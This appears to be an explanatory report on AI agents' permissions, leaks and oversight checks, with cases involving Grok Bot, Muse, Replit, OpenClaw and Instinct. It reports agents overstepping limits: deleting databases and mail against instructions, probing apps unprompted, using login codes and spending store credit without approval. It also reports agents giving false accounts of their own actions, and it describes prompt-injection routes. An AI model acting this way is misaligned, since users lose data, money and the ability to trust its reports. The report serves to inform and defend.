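### Shane Mac's two agents

Shane Mac, the chief executive of the software company XMTP Labs, had tried to keep his accounts apart. He used two agents in SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. "Personal CFO" had read-only access to his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" was connected to his company's Slack. According to the Austrian newspaper Heute, the finance agent was supposed to send a monthly summary of his money only to him.

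Then an employee sent Mac a screenshot. Mint reports that a team Slack message showed his current and savings account balances, the costs of building work on a house, and his recurring payments for Netflix and car insurance. Other executives could see the message for about two hours, according to Heute. When Mac asked for an explanation, the agent apologised for choosing the "wrong audience for personal cash".

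Reports differ on how the figures got there. Heute, drawing on the German technology site t3n, reports that the finance agent had no access to Slack, but the two agents could communicate. Because one of them had the title CFO, the other judged the executives' channel a sensible place for its report and posted it. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, likewise says the leak happened after the agents shared one cloud computer. Mint reports that the agent confused chat groups with similar names. Mac wrote in a follow-up post that the agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly", whereas Heute quotes him as saying that the scariest part was that nobody had asked for the post.

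The public accounts don't settle the matter, but both versions could be true of different steps. The bank summary first had to reach an agent that could post in Slack, and that agent then had to choose a channel. A mix-up over names explains the second step, but it explains the first only if the finance agent could post in Slack itself, which Heute denies. Mac's two remarks can also be reconciled if he gave a vague instruction about where to send the summary but never asked for it to go to his colleagues.

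The product's design allowed either version. In August, before the leak, SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot* documentation said that all of a user's agents, which it calls Bots, share one cloud computer with its files, browser sessions and logins. It presented this as an advantage because agents could message each other and pass on tasks without going through the owner. By late October, SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps* also said that connectors are "account-wide". If they already were when the leak happened, Personal CFO could have used the Slack connector without Chief of Staff's help.

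SpaceXAI warns users in its *Frequently asked questions*, "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." Mac had done that, but he had hardly misused the product. In its announcement, SpaceXAI described its own staff running several Bots at once, with a "chief of staff" above specialists for jobs such as expenses and the inbox. Mac's names for his agents follow the same pattern, which only works if information moves between them.

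Splitting a setup reduces the number of routes when the parts are separate. Mac's two sources and two destinations shared one system, which made four routes, including one from the bank to Slack. He believed he had only two, from the bank to himself and from Slack back to Slack. The designer could cut her twelve routes to six by using two unconnected assistants, one with only her mail and calendar (2 × 2 = 4 routes) and the other with only her table and payments (1 × 2 = 2). None of the six would lead from a stranger's email to a payment. She would lose the assistant that chases unpaid invoices by email, because that job needs both the table and the mailbox.

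Mac's case involved no attack, and it had only two of Willison's three ingredients, private data and a way to send it out. No single permission failed. The bank connection was read-only, which is how PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) describes the Finance integration that SpaceXAI launched on September 26. Accounts connect through Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other software, so Grok never receives the bank password. These protections keep an agent from moving money, but it can still pass on the figures it reads.

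Otsuka and colleagues recommend narrower permissions at each handover, but these might not have prevented the leak either. According to Heute, Chief of Staff already had its own legitimate permission to post in Slack. The bank figures lacked a restriction that stayed with them wherever they went, such as a label reading "only for Shane". The IFTTT researchers attached labels of roughly this kind to triggers and actions. But once a model has read the figures and written a summary, ordinary software can't easily tell which sentences should still carry the label.

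A single publicised leak is little evidence of how often such leaks happen. PYMNTS reported that Grok Bot had 418,000 weekly users in mid-September, but there is no count of how many ran a personal and a work agent side by side. Mac said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. SpaceXAI's documentation still described a shared computer and account-wide connectors in late October, so the fix can't have been to separate the agents. According to Heute, Mac switched off all his personal connectors for the time being.

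### Routes that are not on the list of connections

Some routes go through things a user would not think of as connections. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, told the Wall Street Journal that her Instinct agent normally sends her a link to approve before it spends money. She had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent for alternatives from the same site. It sent a link for its choice, and she didn't approve it, but the shop emailed her a confirmation anyway. She thinks the approval link covered only credit cards, and the agent had paid with store credit from the return. If she is right, the return gave the agent a way to pay without her approval, even though nobody had changed a setting.

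Access to an inbox can also give an AI agent access to other accounts. Business Insider reported in September 2026 that Mehdi Jamei's agent used a login code from his connected inbox to enter another service. Many websites email a short code to check that the person logging in owns the account. This works only if nobody else can read the owner's email. An agent that can read the inbox and use a browser can request the code, find it and type it in.

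Permission to read a user's email gives an assistant part of what it needs to log in to other accounts, including some the user has never connected. If a site lets people log in with an emailed code alone, access to the inbox is enough. If the site also requires a password, the code is meant to be a second, independent proof of identity, but an assistant with both the saved password and the mailbox can provide both. Password resets work in a similar way. In a hypothetical attack described by Willison, an email asks an assistant to forward reset messages to a stranger. Using a code to finish a task the owner requested is much more innocent, and may be what the owner wants, but it requires the same access.

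SpaceXAI expects the user to take control of the cloud computer when a login requires a two-factor code. But if a Bot can also read the mailbox where the code arrives, it can get the code without the user. The mail service can't easily prevent this, because permission to read messages normally includes those containing login codes.

The route count leaves this out. Suppose the designer has an account with an online bookkeeping service and has never linked it to her assistant. The service is then neither a source nor an action in the table of twelve. But if she gives the assistant a browser and the site accepts emailed login codes, the assistant can read and change her books. There would be no bookkeeping access grant for her to revoke, and the service's log would show an ordinary login with the correct code.

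## Do users understand what they have allowed?

A freelance designer who lets an AI assistant read her email may not realise that it can also read any login codes sent there. To look for such gaps in understanding, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 adults in the United States which data they would let an assistant use, then compared the answers with what the task needed (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*).

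Participants imagined they were training a futuristic personal assistant. On a website built for the study, each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as a travel-booking service. They could choose to always share, share now but ask next time, refuse now but ask next time, or never share. In five of the questions, the researchers added data that the task didn't need, to imitate an assistant that makes a mistake or that an attacker has manipulated.

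Participants chose "always share" for about a third of the data on average, and 82.8 per cent chose it at least once. In questions about work, they chose it for 44 per cent of calendar data and 28 per cent of email data. Across subjects, the average ranged from 56 per cent for entertainment to 22 per cent for finance. The consumer surveys by Thales and SEON found similar caution about money.

When the questions included unnecessary data, the share of participants who chose "always share" at least once fell to 74.4 per cent, while the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0 to 78.8 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing mistakes made some people more careful. Part of the fall may have occurred because participants had fewer chances to choose "always share" in these five questions than in the other 15. The rise in "never share" is better evidence of greater care,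 since it occurred despite fewer chances to choose that answer.

Participants also identified the data they thought a task required. When they wrongly believed an item was necessary, they shared it 78 per cent of the time. When they correctly recognised an item as unnecessary, they still shared it 38 per cent of the time, and chose "always share" 17 per cent of the time. Misunderstanding the task therefore explains only some of the excess sharing. People may have thought some items were harmless. For example, they shared the name of a Slack workspace unnecessarily in 89 per cent of cases, but often withheld a Social Security number that the task did need.

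No participant made the appropriate choice every time, and only 18.7 per cent did so for at least nine-tenths of the data. A choice counted as appropriate if it matched the researchers' list of what each tool needed, so knowingly sharing a harmless extra counted as an error. The participants had nothing at stake, which may have made them careless. But the researchers asked them about privacy beforehand and put a warning on every permission question, which is more preparation than most people get before they connect a mailbox. The study covered only data sharing, and someone who understands those questions could still be wrong about what an assistant may send or buy.

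### Predicting what a user would allow

Wu and colleagues then built a program to make these decisions for people, because an assistant may need too many pieces of data to ask about each one. The program combines a language model's prediction, based on the user's earlier decisions, with the choices of similar users. It predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly, and 94.4 per cent when only high-confidence predictions were counted. Accuracy was 66.9 per cent for users with no earlier decisions, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8 per cent.

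The 85.1 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because most of the answers were probably the same. The researchers also report a precision of 92.8 per cent and a recall of 85.2 per cent. If these figures refer to decisions to share, 92.8 per cent of the program's decisions to share matched the user's choice, and it found 85.2 per cent of the items the user would have shared. On that assumption, the three figures imply that users shared about 70 per cent of the items in the test, so a program that always said yes would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. They also imply that the program would have shared about 15 per cent of the items that users wanted to keep private.

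The program learns from what people chose, and they often chose to share more than the task needed. Even if it predicted the designer's choices perfectly, it would repeat her mistakes without giving her another chance to notice them. It would still save her from answering the same question forty times, and it might be better suited to calendar entries than to bank details.

### "Allow always"

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day he learned that a stranger had come to his house late at night. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Muse had accepted the buyer's offer and given him Robb's address. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was not there.

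Robb later worked out that he had given Muse permission to share his pickup address. As Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* explains, Muse had made a reply template that included the address, and he had chosen "allow always" for it instead of "allow one time". Muse then sent the reply to everyone who made an offer. Robb had assumed that it would check with him before giving out the address. Early reports had suggested that Muse might have overstepped its permissions, and Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that it was unclear whether it had done so or used authorisation it already had.

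Part of Robb's mistake was expecting another request before the next message. But his choice also affected who would receive his address. He could have approved one message after looking at that buyer, but by approving the template permanently, he agreed to send his address to people who had not yet contacted him. A designer who clicks "Always allow" on a reply containing her bank details could make the same mistake, even if she reads every word of it.

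It's less clear whether Robb had also given Muse permission to accept offers. The published explanations connect "allow always" with the address, but he told the Associated Press that he had expected Muse to check before accepting an offer as well. The permission also doesn't explain everything that went wrong. For another item, Muse seems to have suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum, which Meta acknowledged was an error.

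People can also misjudge what happens when a permission ends. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that withdrawing an agent's access doesn't take back the data it has already seen. With OpenAI's dots, for example, a user can stop a dot and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but that doesn't automatically delete what the dot already received. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but the buyer still knows where he lives.

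### Access the user did not know about

An employee at Meta was using the AI agent Muse on her own phone when it reminded her to answer her sister's message in Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had not knowingly connected. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps," she wrote in an internal post. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, which he had found out after it brought up apps he hadn't connected either. Reuters reviewed her post and more than two dozen others for *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which appeared in The Straits Times.

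Reuters then tested Muse with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that when the testers asked for Signal messages on an Android phone, Muse got them through its permission to read notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and accessibility tools, which let a program read and operate what is on the screen. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Muse read the messages on devices that had already decrypted them for their owner, so it did not have to break the encryption that protects Signal messages on their way between phones.

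The employee seems to have assumed that Muse could not read Signal unless she connected it. Connectors do work that way, but a permission to read notifications covers messages from any app that displays them in notifications. Someone could check Muse's list of connectors, find no Signal there, and wrongly conclude that Muse could not read Signal messages.

Meta called the examples Reuters collected "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Google likewise said that Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications. These statements seem to contradict the colleague's description of the access as a default. They could all be right if Muse's setup leads every new user to Android's permission screen, where most people agree in order to finish installing the app. In that case the user gave permission, but may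 not have realized that "notifications" included her sister's messages.

UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats* reports that Meta also told Ars Technica that employees use different versions of Muse from the public. The problems in the internal posts may therefore not all affect other users. This explanation is less convincing for Signal, because outside tests reproduced the access and suggested that other people could be affected. After the report, Signal blocked screenshots of its app, but its president, Whittaker, called the remedy incomplete because an agent might still find messages in the files on a device.

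Jason Aten's case began similarly but is harder to explain. Aten, a technology columnist for Inc., installed Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for testing new agents. On September 19, Muse suggested a column idea drawn from a conversation about new iPhones that he was having with his podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app. It also mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. In the column quoted by TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Aten remembers "explicitly choosing" not to give Muse access to his messages. He then found that message syncing was active and had reached row 187,462 of his Messages database.

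Meta denied that Muse could have done this without his consent. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that, according to Meta, a user must turn on both Muse's connector for Messages and Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that lets a program read protected files, including the Messages database. Meta executive David Singleton said even a bug in Muse could not get around this protection. Aten replied that Full Disk Access had been off. According to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* ("Meta's agent Muse claimed it had seen only notifications"), he said Muse did not even appear in the Mac's list for that permission.

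A software developer's experiment supports Meta on the technical point. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding code to his own Mac app to try to read his Messages database, which the Mac blocked. When he tried to reach the database through another program that might already have Full Disk Access, the Mac displayed a request that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the database without permission. However, he tested on a different computer, and he notes that it is very hard to find out afterwards what happened on Aten's.

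Centrum.cz lists several remaining explanations: a permission that Aten gave and forgot, a fault in the interface, a misreading of what had synced, or a real bug. We can't tell which is right from the row number, because programs often record the last row they have seen so that they can fetch only newer ones, and Aten didn't know how many messages the number represented. The Signal tests add another possibility, because on a Mac, Muse could read messages from the screen without a connector. That might explain how it knew about the conversation, but not why the database was synced.

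If Meta is right, Aten misunderstood what he had allowed, but by his own account he understood his settings and the software did not follow them. He said that even a misunderstanding would be bad, because people should not "end up surprised by this kind of thing".

Even a user who knowingly turns on Full Disk Access may underestimate it. RBC-Ukraine's *Скандал з iMessage* ("The iMessage scandal") cites the Mac security specialist Patrick Wardle, who pointed out that the setting technically lets a program read any file on the computer, including browser history and chats. A mailbox can also hold more than its owner thinks of when connecting it. Engadget gives the example of someone who once emailed a copy of an identity document or a medical record. An agent with access to that mailbox can read the attachment, however old it is. It can also read messages from friends and relatives who never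 agreed to give it access.

On October 2, Apple announced that it would add controls because agents were getting broad access without users' "full knowledge and understanding". A test version of its Mac software, released on November 16, separates accessibility access from wider control of the device. But permissions that users have already granted stay in effect after the update unless users change them, even if they misunderstood the original request.

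### Instructions that the agent did not follow

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service where users create software by describing it to an AI agent. He declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway. By Lemkin's account on X, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

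Lemkin had given the agent clear written instructions, but the freeze was only text in a conversation. The agent still had permission to change the live database, and Lemkin concluded afterwards that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases, and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Both measures limit what the agent can do when it fails to follow an instruction.

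In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. It began deleting messages without her approval. She wrote on X that it didn't stop when she told it to from her phone, so she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Yue had tested the same workflow for weeks on a small inbox, where it behaved as she wanted. She said the real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compact the conversation, which means replacing earlier text with a summary to make room for more. By her account, OpenClaw lost her instruction to wait when it did this. Her tests had shown that the model would follow the instruction while it was still in the conversation, but not whether the instruction would survive a much longer task. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions even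 after OpenClaw lost the instruction.

Neither Lemkin nor Yue was a beginner, and both had thought about the danger and given a sensible instruction. Their trust was understandable, because an assistant that has obeyed an instruction fifty times looks the same to the user as one that a setting forces to obey, until it disobeys.

SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is a more recent example, though the evidence comes from NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that NewCore counted 31 attempts by two Bots to reach apps on its employees' accounts over five days, all of which failed. One employee had told a Bot four times not to act on its own, but the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to. SpaceXAI confirmed to NewCore that there was no switch to turn this behaviour off. It then added one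 that lets team account administrators disable "proactive" messages, which are on by default.

### Who reports these cases, and what the agents say

Most of these people were early users with an audience or a professional interest in AI. Robb reviews gadgets, Aten writes a column, and Lemkin was posting about his project as he went. They could describe their problems in detail and get a reply from an executive. The Meta employees had a feedback group for reporting problems, and few would post there to say that Muse had done what they expected. Nobody can calculate how common such problems are from these reports without knowing how many people gave similar permissions and had no trouble.

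The cases could also make misunderstandings seem rarer than they are. Robb discovered his mistake because a buyer came to his door. If the first people to make an offer had lost interest, he might still believe that Muse asks before giving out his address. A user whose agent can read her notifications but never mentions them has no reason to check that permission. So the lack of complaints from most of Muse's 10 million users is weak evidence that they know what it can read.

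It can also be hard to tell from a complaint whether a permission was involved. Muse sent one Meta employee two bank balances among its usual updates about fishing weather and tides. He had never connected a bank account and feared the balances were someone else's. Meta said that many such messages were hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up, and that it had fixed the problem. Reuters could not determine whether the balances were real. Another employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without authorisation, but nobody outside Meta knows what that person's settings allowed.

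Asking the agent doesn't settle such questions. Muse told Aten that it had only seen notifications. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that it also told him it had no access to his chat history. Meta and Aten disagree about almost everything else, but both say that the explanation about notifications was wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he later did. When he asked it for a cause, it said that it had "panicked", but the model generated that text in response to his question, and it doesn't establish the cause.

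An agent can be wrong about what it did without intending to deceive. Unless its software gives it a record of its actions, it has to produce an explanation from the conversation, which may be plausible but false. A user who relies on that explanation may change the wrong setting. If Aten had believed Muse, he would have turned off notifications and left the syncing on. The Grok Bots likewise denied what they had done when NewCore asked, and their history contained no record of the 31 attempts.

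## What checks exist when nobody reviews the whole setup?

Several companies each check the part of the designer's setup they are responsible for. Her assistant's vendor reviews the connectors in its directory, Google sets conditions for programs that read Gmail, and her payment provider may ask her to confirm a payment. But the worst risks in her setup come from the way the parts combine.

### What a directory review covers

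Businesses submit connectors to Meta, which must approve them before listing them in Muse's directory, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic and OpenAI also review connectors before listing them. Both have asked developers to label which tools only read data and which can delete or overwrite it, and to supply a test account for reviewers to try them.

Such a review can catch a mail connector whose "send" tool is wrongly labeled as harmless. But the reviewers test one connector at a time, on sample data. They can't know that the designer will also attach a payment account, that any incoming email will start her assistant, or that she has told it not to ask before acting. They also approve only the version they test, and vendors often add tools later.

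Custom servers get less scrutiny. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) says that OpenAI does not "vet or certify" them, although it blocks known malicious domains and runs checks on actions that can write. It adds that ChatGPT should always ask for the user's approval before a write operation on a custom server.

The same document describes a check that comes closer to reviewing a combination. A plugin can bundle several apps, MCP servers, written instructions and scripts that run at set moments. Before distributing it, a company can list which servers it starts, which credentials it needs and which outside services may receive data. This review covers only a single package. A user who installs two plugins creates a combination that is not described in either package, and few freelancers would read the files in either.

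### What Google requires of mail apps

Google classes permission to read or change Gmail messages as a restricted scope, which developers may request only for email programs, backup, productivity features, and reporting services such as parcel tracking. They may request only the permissions that their current features need. They must follow the Cloud Application Security Assessment, a set of security requirements, and use some protection against prompt injection. Google may also require periodic inspections by an outside assessor.

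Google's policy also requires apps to ask for data in context, and gives the example that users should confirm when an agent invokes a tool. A strict reading would prohibit Claude from sending mail in Auto mode. Anthropic documents that mode openly, so Google presumably reads the policy more loosely or has not enforced it.

These requirements make it less likely that a careless developer will leak the designer's access token. But Google assesses the developer's program, which is the same for every user. If an assistant qualifies as a productivity app, a million people can connect it to Gmail, and Google's assessment does not cover the setup of a user who has also given it a payment tool.

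### From February 1, 2027

Google announced stricter access rules for Workspace, its set of office services that includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive, in a November 24, 2026 post titled *Built for trust and control*. From February 1, 2027, AI agents must reach Workspace data through Google's own MCP servers or its command-line tool, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Conventional apps can keep using the older REST APIs, which let a program send requests directly to each service.

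Google's reason is that it built the older interfaces "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*. This is an example of the confused deputy problem in Gmail.

Under the new rule, an external agent must use a client ID reserved for agents, so that people can tell it apart from an ordinary app. Google's servers will also require the user to confirm sensitive operations. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) lists sending mail outside the organisation, changing who can open a Drive file, and editing data in bulk. An agent can still save drafts without confirmation.

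This means the service asks for confirmation instead of the assistant. If Google asks before sending an email, choosing Auto mode in Claude or "Allow all actions" in ChatGPT should not turn that confirmation off. But Mynavi News reports that the confirmations follow policies set by a company's administrator, and a personal Gmail account has no administrator. It is unclear whether the designer would be asked for confirmation on such an account, or could turn it off.

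It is also unclear how firmly Google will keep agents off the old interfaces. Its terms require them to switch, but Gerke's *Google zieht die Zügel an* ("Google tightens the reins") describes the technical measure as a cap, which limits agents that stay on the REST APIs to the free tier's quotas, whatever their developers pay. All users of an assistant share its developer's quota, so a cap would quickly hamper a popular product, but a script one person wrote for her own mailbox might never reach it. Google says over 99 per cent of active developers already fit within the free limits, according to the Czech technology site Dotekománie.

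An agent that works in a browser can avoid both interfaces by opening Gmail's web page in the user's session, where its clicks look like the user's. PYMNTS describes a user who asked Instinct to find a table at a New York restaurant through the booking service Resy. Around the time new reservations were released, the agent sent a request every 0.4 seconds. Resy deactivated the user's account and cancelled his future bookings. The pace of the requests revealed the agent, but one that opens Gmail twice a day to send three messages would look much like its owner.

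The table compares what each of these checks covers with what it leaves out.

| Who checks | What they examine | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant vendor, before listing a connector | One connector's tools, on a test account | A user's other connections, triggers and settings |
| Google, before approving a mail app | The app's purpose, scopes and security | What else a particular user attaches, and what starts the assistant |
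| Google's servers, under the new rule | Each agent request to a Google service | Payment accounts and other outside services, triggers, and settings in the assistant |
| Payment provider | Payee and amount | The email that led to the payment |

Once the assistant is running, its vendor has a record of the user's connections, triggers and settings. When the designer creates her email trigger, the vendor could warn her that any stranger can now start an assistant that has a payment tool.

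### A workspace with an administrator, and one without

In a managed workspace, an administrator can at least limit the combination of connected apps in advance. According to OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi* ("Admin controls, security and compliance for plugins and apps"), the administrator can choose who may use an app, which of its actions are available, and when ChatGPT must ask before using it.

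For apps that support control of individual actions, the administrator can allow all actions, allow only those that read, or choose from a list. If she chooses from a list, she also decides whether ChatGPT enables all actions the vendor adds later, only those that read, or none. Either of the last two settings would block a "delete" tool that a file-storage connector gains after people have signed in. Some apps don't support these controls, so the administrator can only allow or block the whole app.

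The apps enabled by default also depend on the plan. OpenAI enables many on ChatGPT Business, the version a small team is likely to buy, while new Enterprise workspaces start with a selected set. A three-person studio therefore starts with more apps enabled than a large company does, and has nobody whose job is to turn them off.

Google offers companies similar controls for agents that employees build without code. Its *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) lists separate identities for agents, records of their actions, and settings for human approval. The designer's workflow for new enquiries does the same kind of job as these agents, but she decides for herself whether it needs any of these controls.

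Even an administrator may not see every connection, because employees can connect a work account to an assistant they pay for themselves. Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to block new connections of this kind for supported apps. The block doesn't disconnect accounts that people have already linked, and it applies only to ChatGPT.

On a personal account, the designer chooses the connectors, agrees to the scopes, sets the permissions, creates the trigger, answers the approval cards and investigates anything that goes wrong. A business plan would give her some useful switches, such as the one for new actions, but it wouldn't provide a second person to review the setup. Some controls also reach administrators first. Google already lets them inspect what agents have done and revoke access from a central console, and plans to give ordinary users the same abilities later.

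### What a payment confirmation proves

OpenAI divides a financial transaction in ChatGPT into four steps:

1. The user installs a plugin, which authorises no transaction.
2. She connects her account at the financial provider and agrees to the permissions it requests.
3. She confirms each proposed transaction on a screen that the provider controls.
4. The provider carries out the transaction and shows a result or receipt.

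This separation prevents the model's text from substituting for the user's consent or the provider's record. If a hostile email leads the model to propose a transaction, the user still has to confirm it with the provider. If the model then wrongly reports that the transaction succeeded, the user can check the receipt. OpenAI warns that neither an approval nor a message in ChatGPT proves that the provider completed the transaction.

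The designer probably can't use this arrangement for her invoices. OpenAI gives trading assets as its example and intends the feature for adults with ChatGPT accounts registered in the United States, but she pays her bills in pounds. She would have to rely on whatever confirmation her payment provider offers.

Payment companies have worked on the related problem of how a shop or bank can tell what the buyer agreed to. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records approval in signed "mandates". A digital signature lets others verify that the holder of a secret key approved a particular text, and it stops matching if anyone alters the text. A buyer who is present signs the finished basket with its items and price, while one who will be away signs an instruction beforehand with conditions such as a maximum price. A further record shows the bank or card network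 that an agent took part.

Suppose the designer signs a basket of printer paper for £85. If somebody changes the amount to £850, the signature no longer matches and the payment should fail. An advance instruction to buy "printer paper, up to £100" gives standing authority within limits that software can enforce, but it protects her less because the wrong paper at £99 satisfies it.

Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in the same month, the agent gives the shop a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Visa and Mastercard had announced schemes in April 2025 that also give the agent a token in place of the card number, with limits that the cardholder can set.

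These schemes help only where the shop, bank and agent have all adopted them. They also don't check whether the buyer had a good reason to approve. If the designer signs for a false invoice because it looks like one from her print shop, the signature is genuine and the amount is correct, but the money goes to the thief.

### Spending without a card

A sensible check can cover too little. Annica Benning's Instinct agent bought a swimsuit with store credit, and she couldn't cancel the order. If she is right about the cause, Instinct's check applied only to card payments, so the purchase went through. A card network's token wouldn't have helped either, because the shop charged no card.

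Mint reports that the same agent also booked her a restaurant table for an evening when it knew she had other plans. The restaurant charged $50 a head for no-shows, so the booking could have cost her money even though the agent paid nothing. She had the agent cancel and ask for the fee to be waived, and the restaurant agreed.

A check against unwanted spending should apply to any action that leaves the user with less money or an obligation to pay. Besides card payments, that includes spending store credit or loyalty points, starting a free trial that becomes a paid subscription, and making a booking with a cancellation fee. The shop is best placed to apply the check because it knows when it is accepting an order, however the customer pays, while an agent using a virtual mouse may see only a button marked "Continue".

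Google's published examples of actions that need confirmation include email to outsiders but not calendar invitations. If invitations don't need confirmation, an assistant could disclose a client's rates in a meeting description without the user's approval.

### Taking access back

Google says that revoking an OAuth grant ends the associated access immediately, according to Help Net Security. The assistant can no longer use that grant to read or send mail, but revoking the grant doesn't recall sent messages, remove mail filters the assistant created, or retrieve copies of what the assistant has already read. If the designer has also let an agent log in to Gmail in its cloud browser, she has to end that session separately.

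In August 2026, people testing Instinct complained about such copies. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reports users' claims that Instinct kept and summarised emails after they had revoked its access. The Geek's *Персональный ИИ-агент Instinct вызвал вопросы к приватности пользователей* ("Personal AI agent Instinct raises questions about user privacy") describes a tester who disconnected his Google account but kept getting summaries. According to the agent's reply to him, it stored messages so that it could search them later. Another tester couldn't delete his Gmail records at first, though Instinct later added a way to do it.

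These are testers' accounts, and Instinct's maker had not commented publicly. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as Muse's answers to Jason Aten showed. But stored messages would explain the summaries even if the agent no longer had access to Gmail. In that case, the revocation worked, but the tester had expected it to do more than it could.

Google's new terms require developers to delete a user's data, and any material derived from it, when she disconnects their tool. While she stays connected, they may keep derived material such as memory indexes and user profiles for only 30 days. These rules give Google grounds to act against a developer who keeps copies, but the user has no practical way to check that the data has been deleted.

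Refusing a task in conversation doesn't revoke any of an assistant's permissions. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that when an employee in NewCore's test refused a Grok Bot's offers of recurring work, it replied, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins". But SpaceXAI's servers ran background checks separately from the tasks he had refused. Turning off notifications doesn't stop these checks either, according to SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié* ("Grok Bot continues its checks despite an employee's repeated refusals").

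A gateway between the Bots and the company's apps stopped all 31 requests. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) explains that the gateway holds a request, notifies the owner's phone and rejects the request if the owner doesn't approve it within three minutes. Playtech.ro's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri* reports that the Bots only tried to read data, though the connected apps also allowed them to send mail and change calendar events.

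NewCore sells this gateway and tested two accounts belonging to its own staff, so the count is weak evidence of how often other people's Bots behave this way. The design is still useful because a gateway records calls to Gmail, Slack, GitHub and Notion in one place outside the assistant, whose own history omitted them. Of the checks described here, it comes closest to monitoring the whole setup, but it can only monitor calls that pass through it, and the owner still has to judge each request. A freelancer would have to buy or run one, then respond to its notifications.

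### What the freelancer can do cheaply

Even without hiring a reviewer, the designer can reduce the harm her assistant could do. Each of the five measures in the table makes the assistant somewhat less convenient for her.

| Measure | What it prevents | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to the customer table | An email can't lead the assistant to change a client's bank details | She enters new customers herself |
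| Drafts instead of sent mail | No email leaves before she has seen it | Clients who write at night wait until morning |
| A separate mailbox for enquiries | The assistant can't read her private mail or login codes | She has two inboxes to check |
| A payment account holding only £200 | A single theft can't exceed £200 | She pays larger bills herself and tops up the account |
| An end date for each access grant | Forgotten connections don't stay open for years | She has to sign in again |

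Making the customer table read-only closes three of the twelve routes through her accounts. Read-only access may be harder to get for Gmail because the Claude connector also requests permission to send email, so she would have to turn off the sending tools inside Claude.

Using drafts is safest for mail to new clients, but those clients would no longer get replies at night, which is why she wanted a trigger in the first place. She would also have to block calendar invitations to guests.

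Google is testing separate accounts for AI agents that work in companies. The agents can have their own email address, calendar and storage, and their actions appear under their own names, according to Wprost's *Gemini pracuje jak kolega z zespołu. Google pokazuje agenta AI dla firm* ("Gemini works like a teammate"). The designer can get much of the same protection by setting up a second mailbox for the assistant and putting its address on her website. Strangers can still write to the assistant there, but her contracts, family messages and password resets stay in the first mailbox. She loses this protection if she forwards everything from the first mailbox to the second.

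The spending cap works only if she turns off the overdraft and any automatic top-up. It then covers every payment from that account, whichever email or tool led to it. A £640 invoice would fail, and she would have to look at it. But a thief could take another £200 after each top-up, which would add up to £2,400 in a year if she refilled the account monthly without reading the statements. The cap also doesn't cover store credit or cancellation fees.

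Google says only that time-limited approvals will come in a future release. Until then, she can set a calendar reminder to disconnect the assistant. If she needs it to chase unpaid invoices only two days a month, it could have access on 24 days a year instead of 365. This protects her if the vendor suffers a breach while the assistant is disconnected. It does less against prompt injection, because a hostile email can sit in her inbox until she reconnects the assistant.

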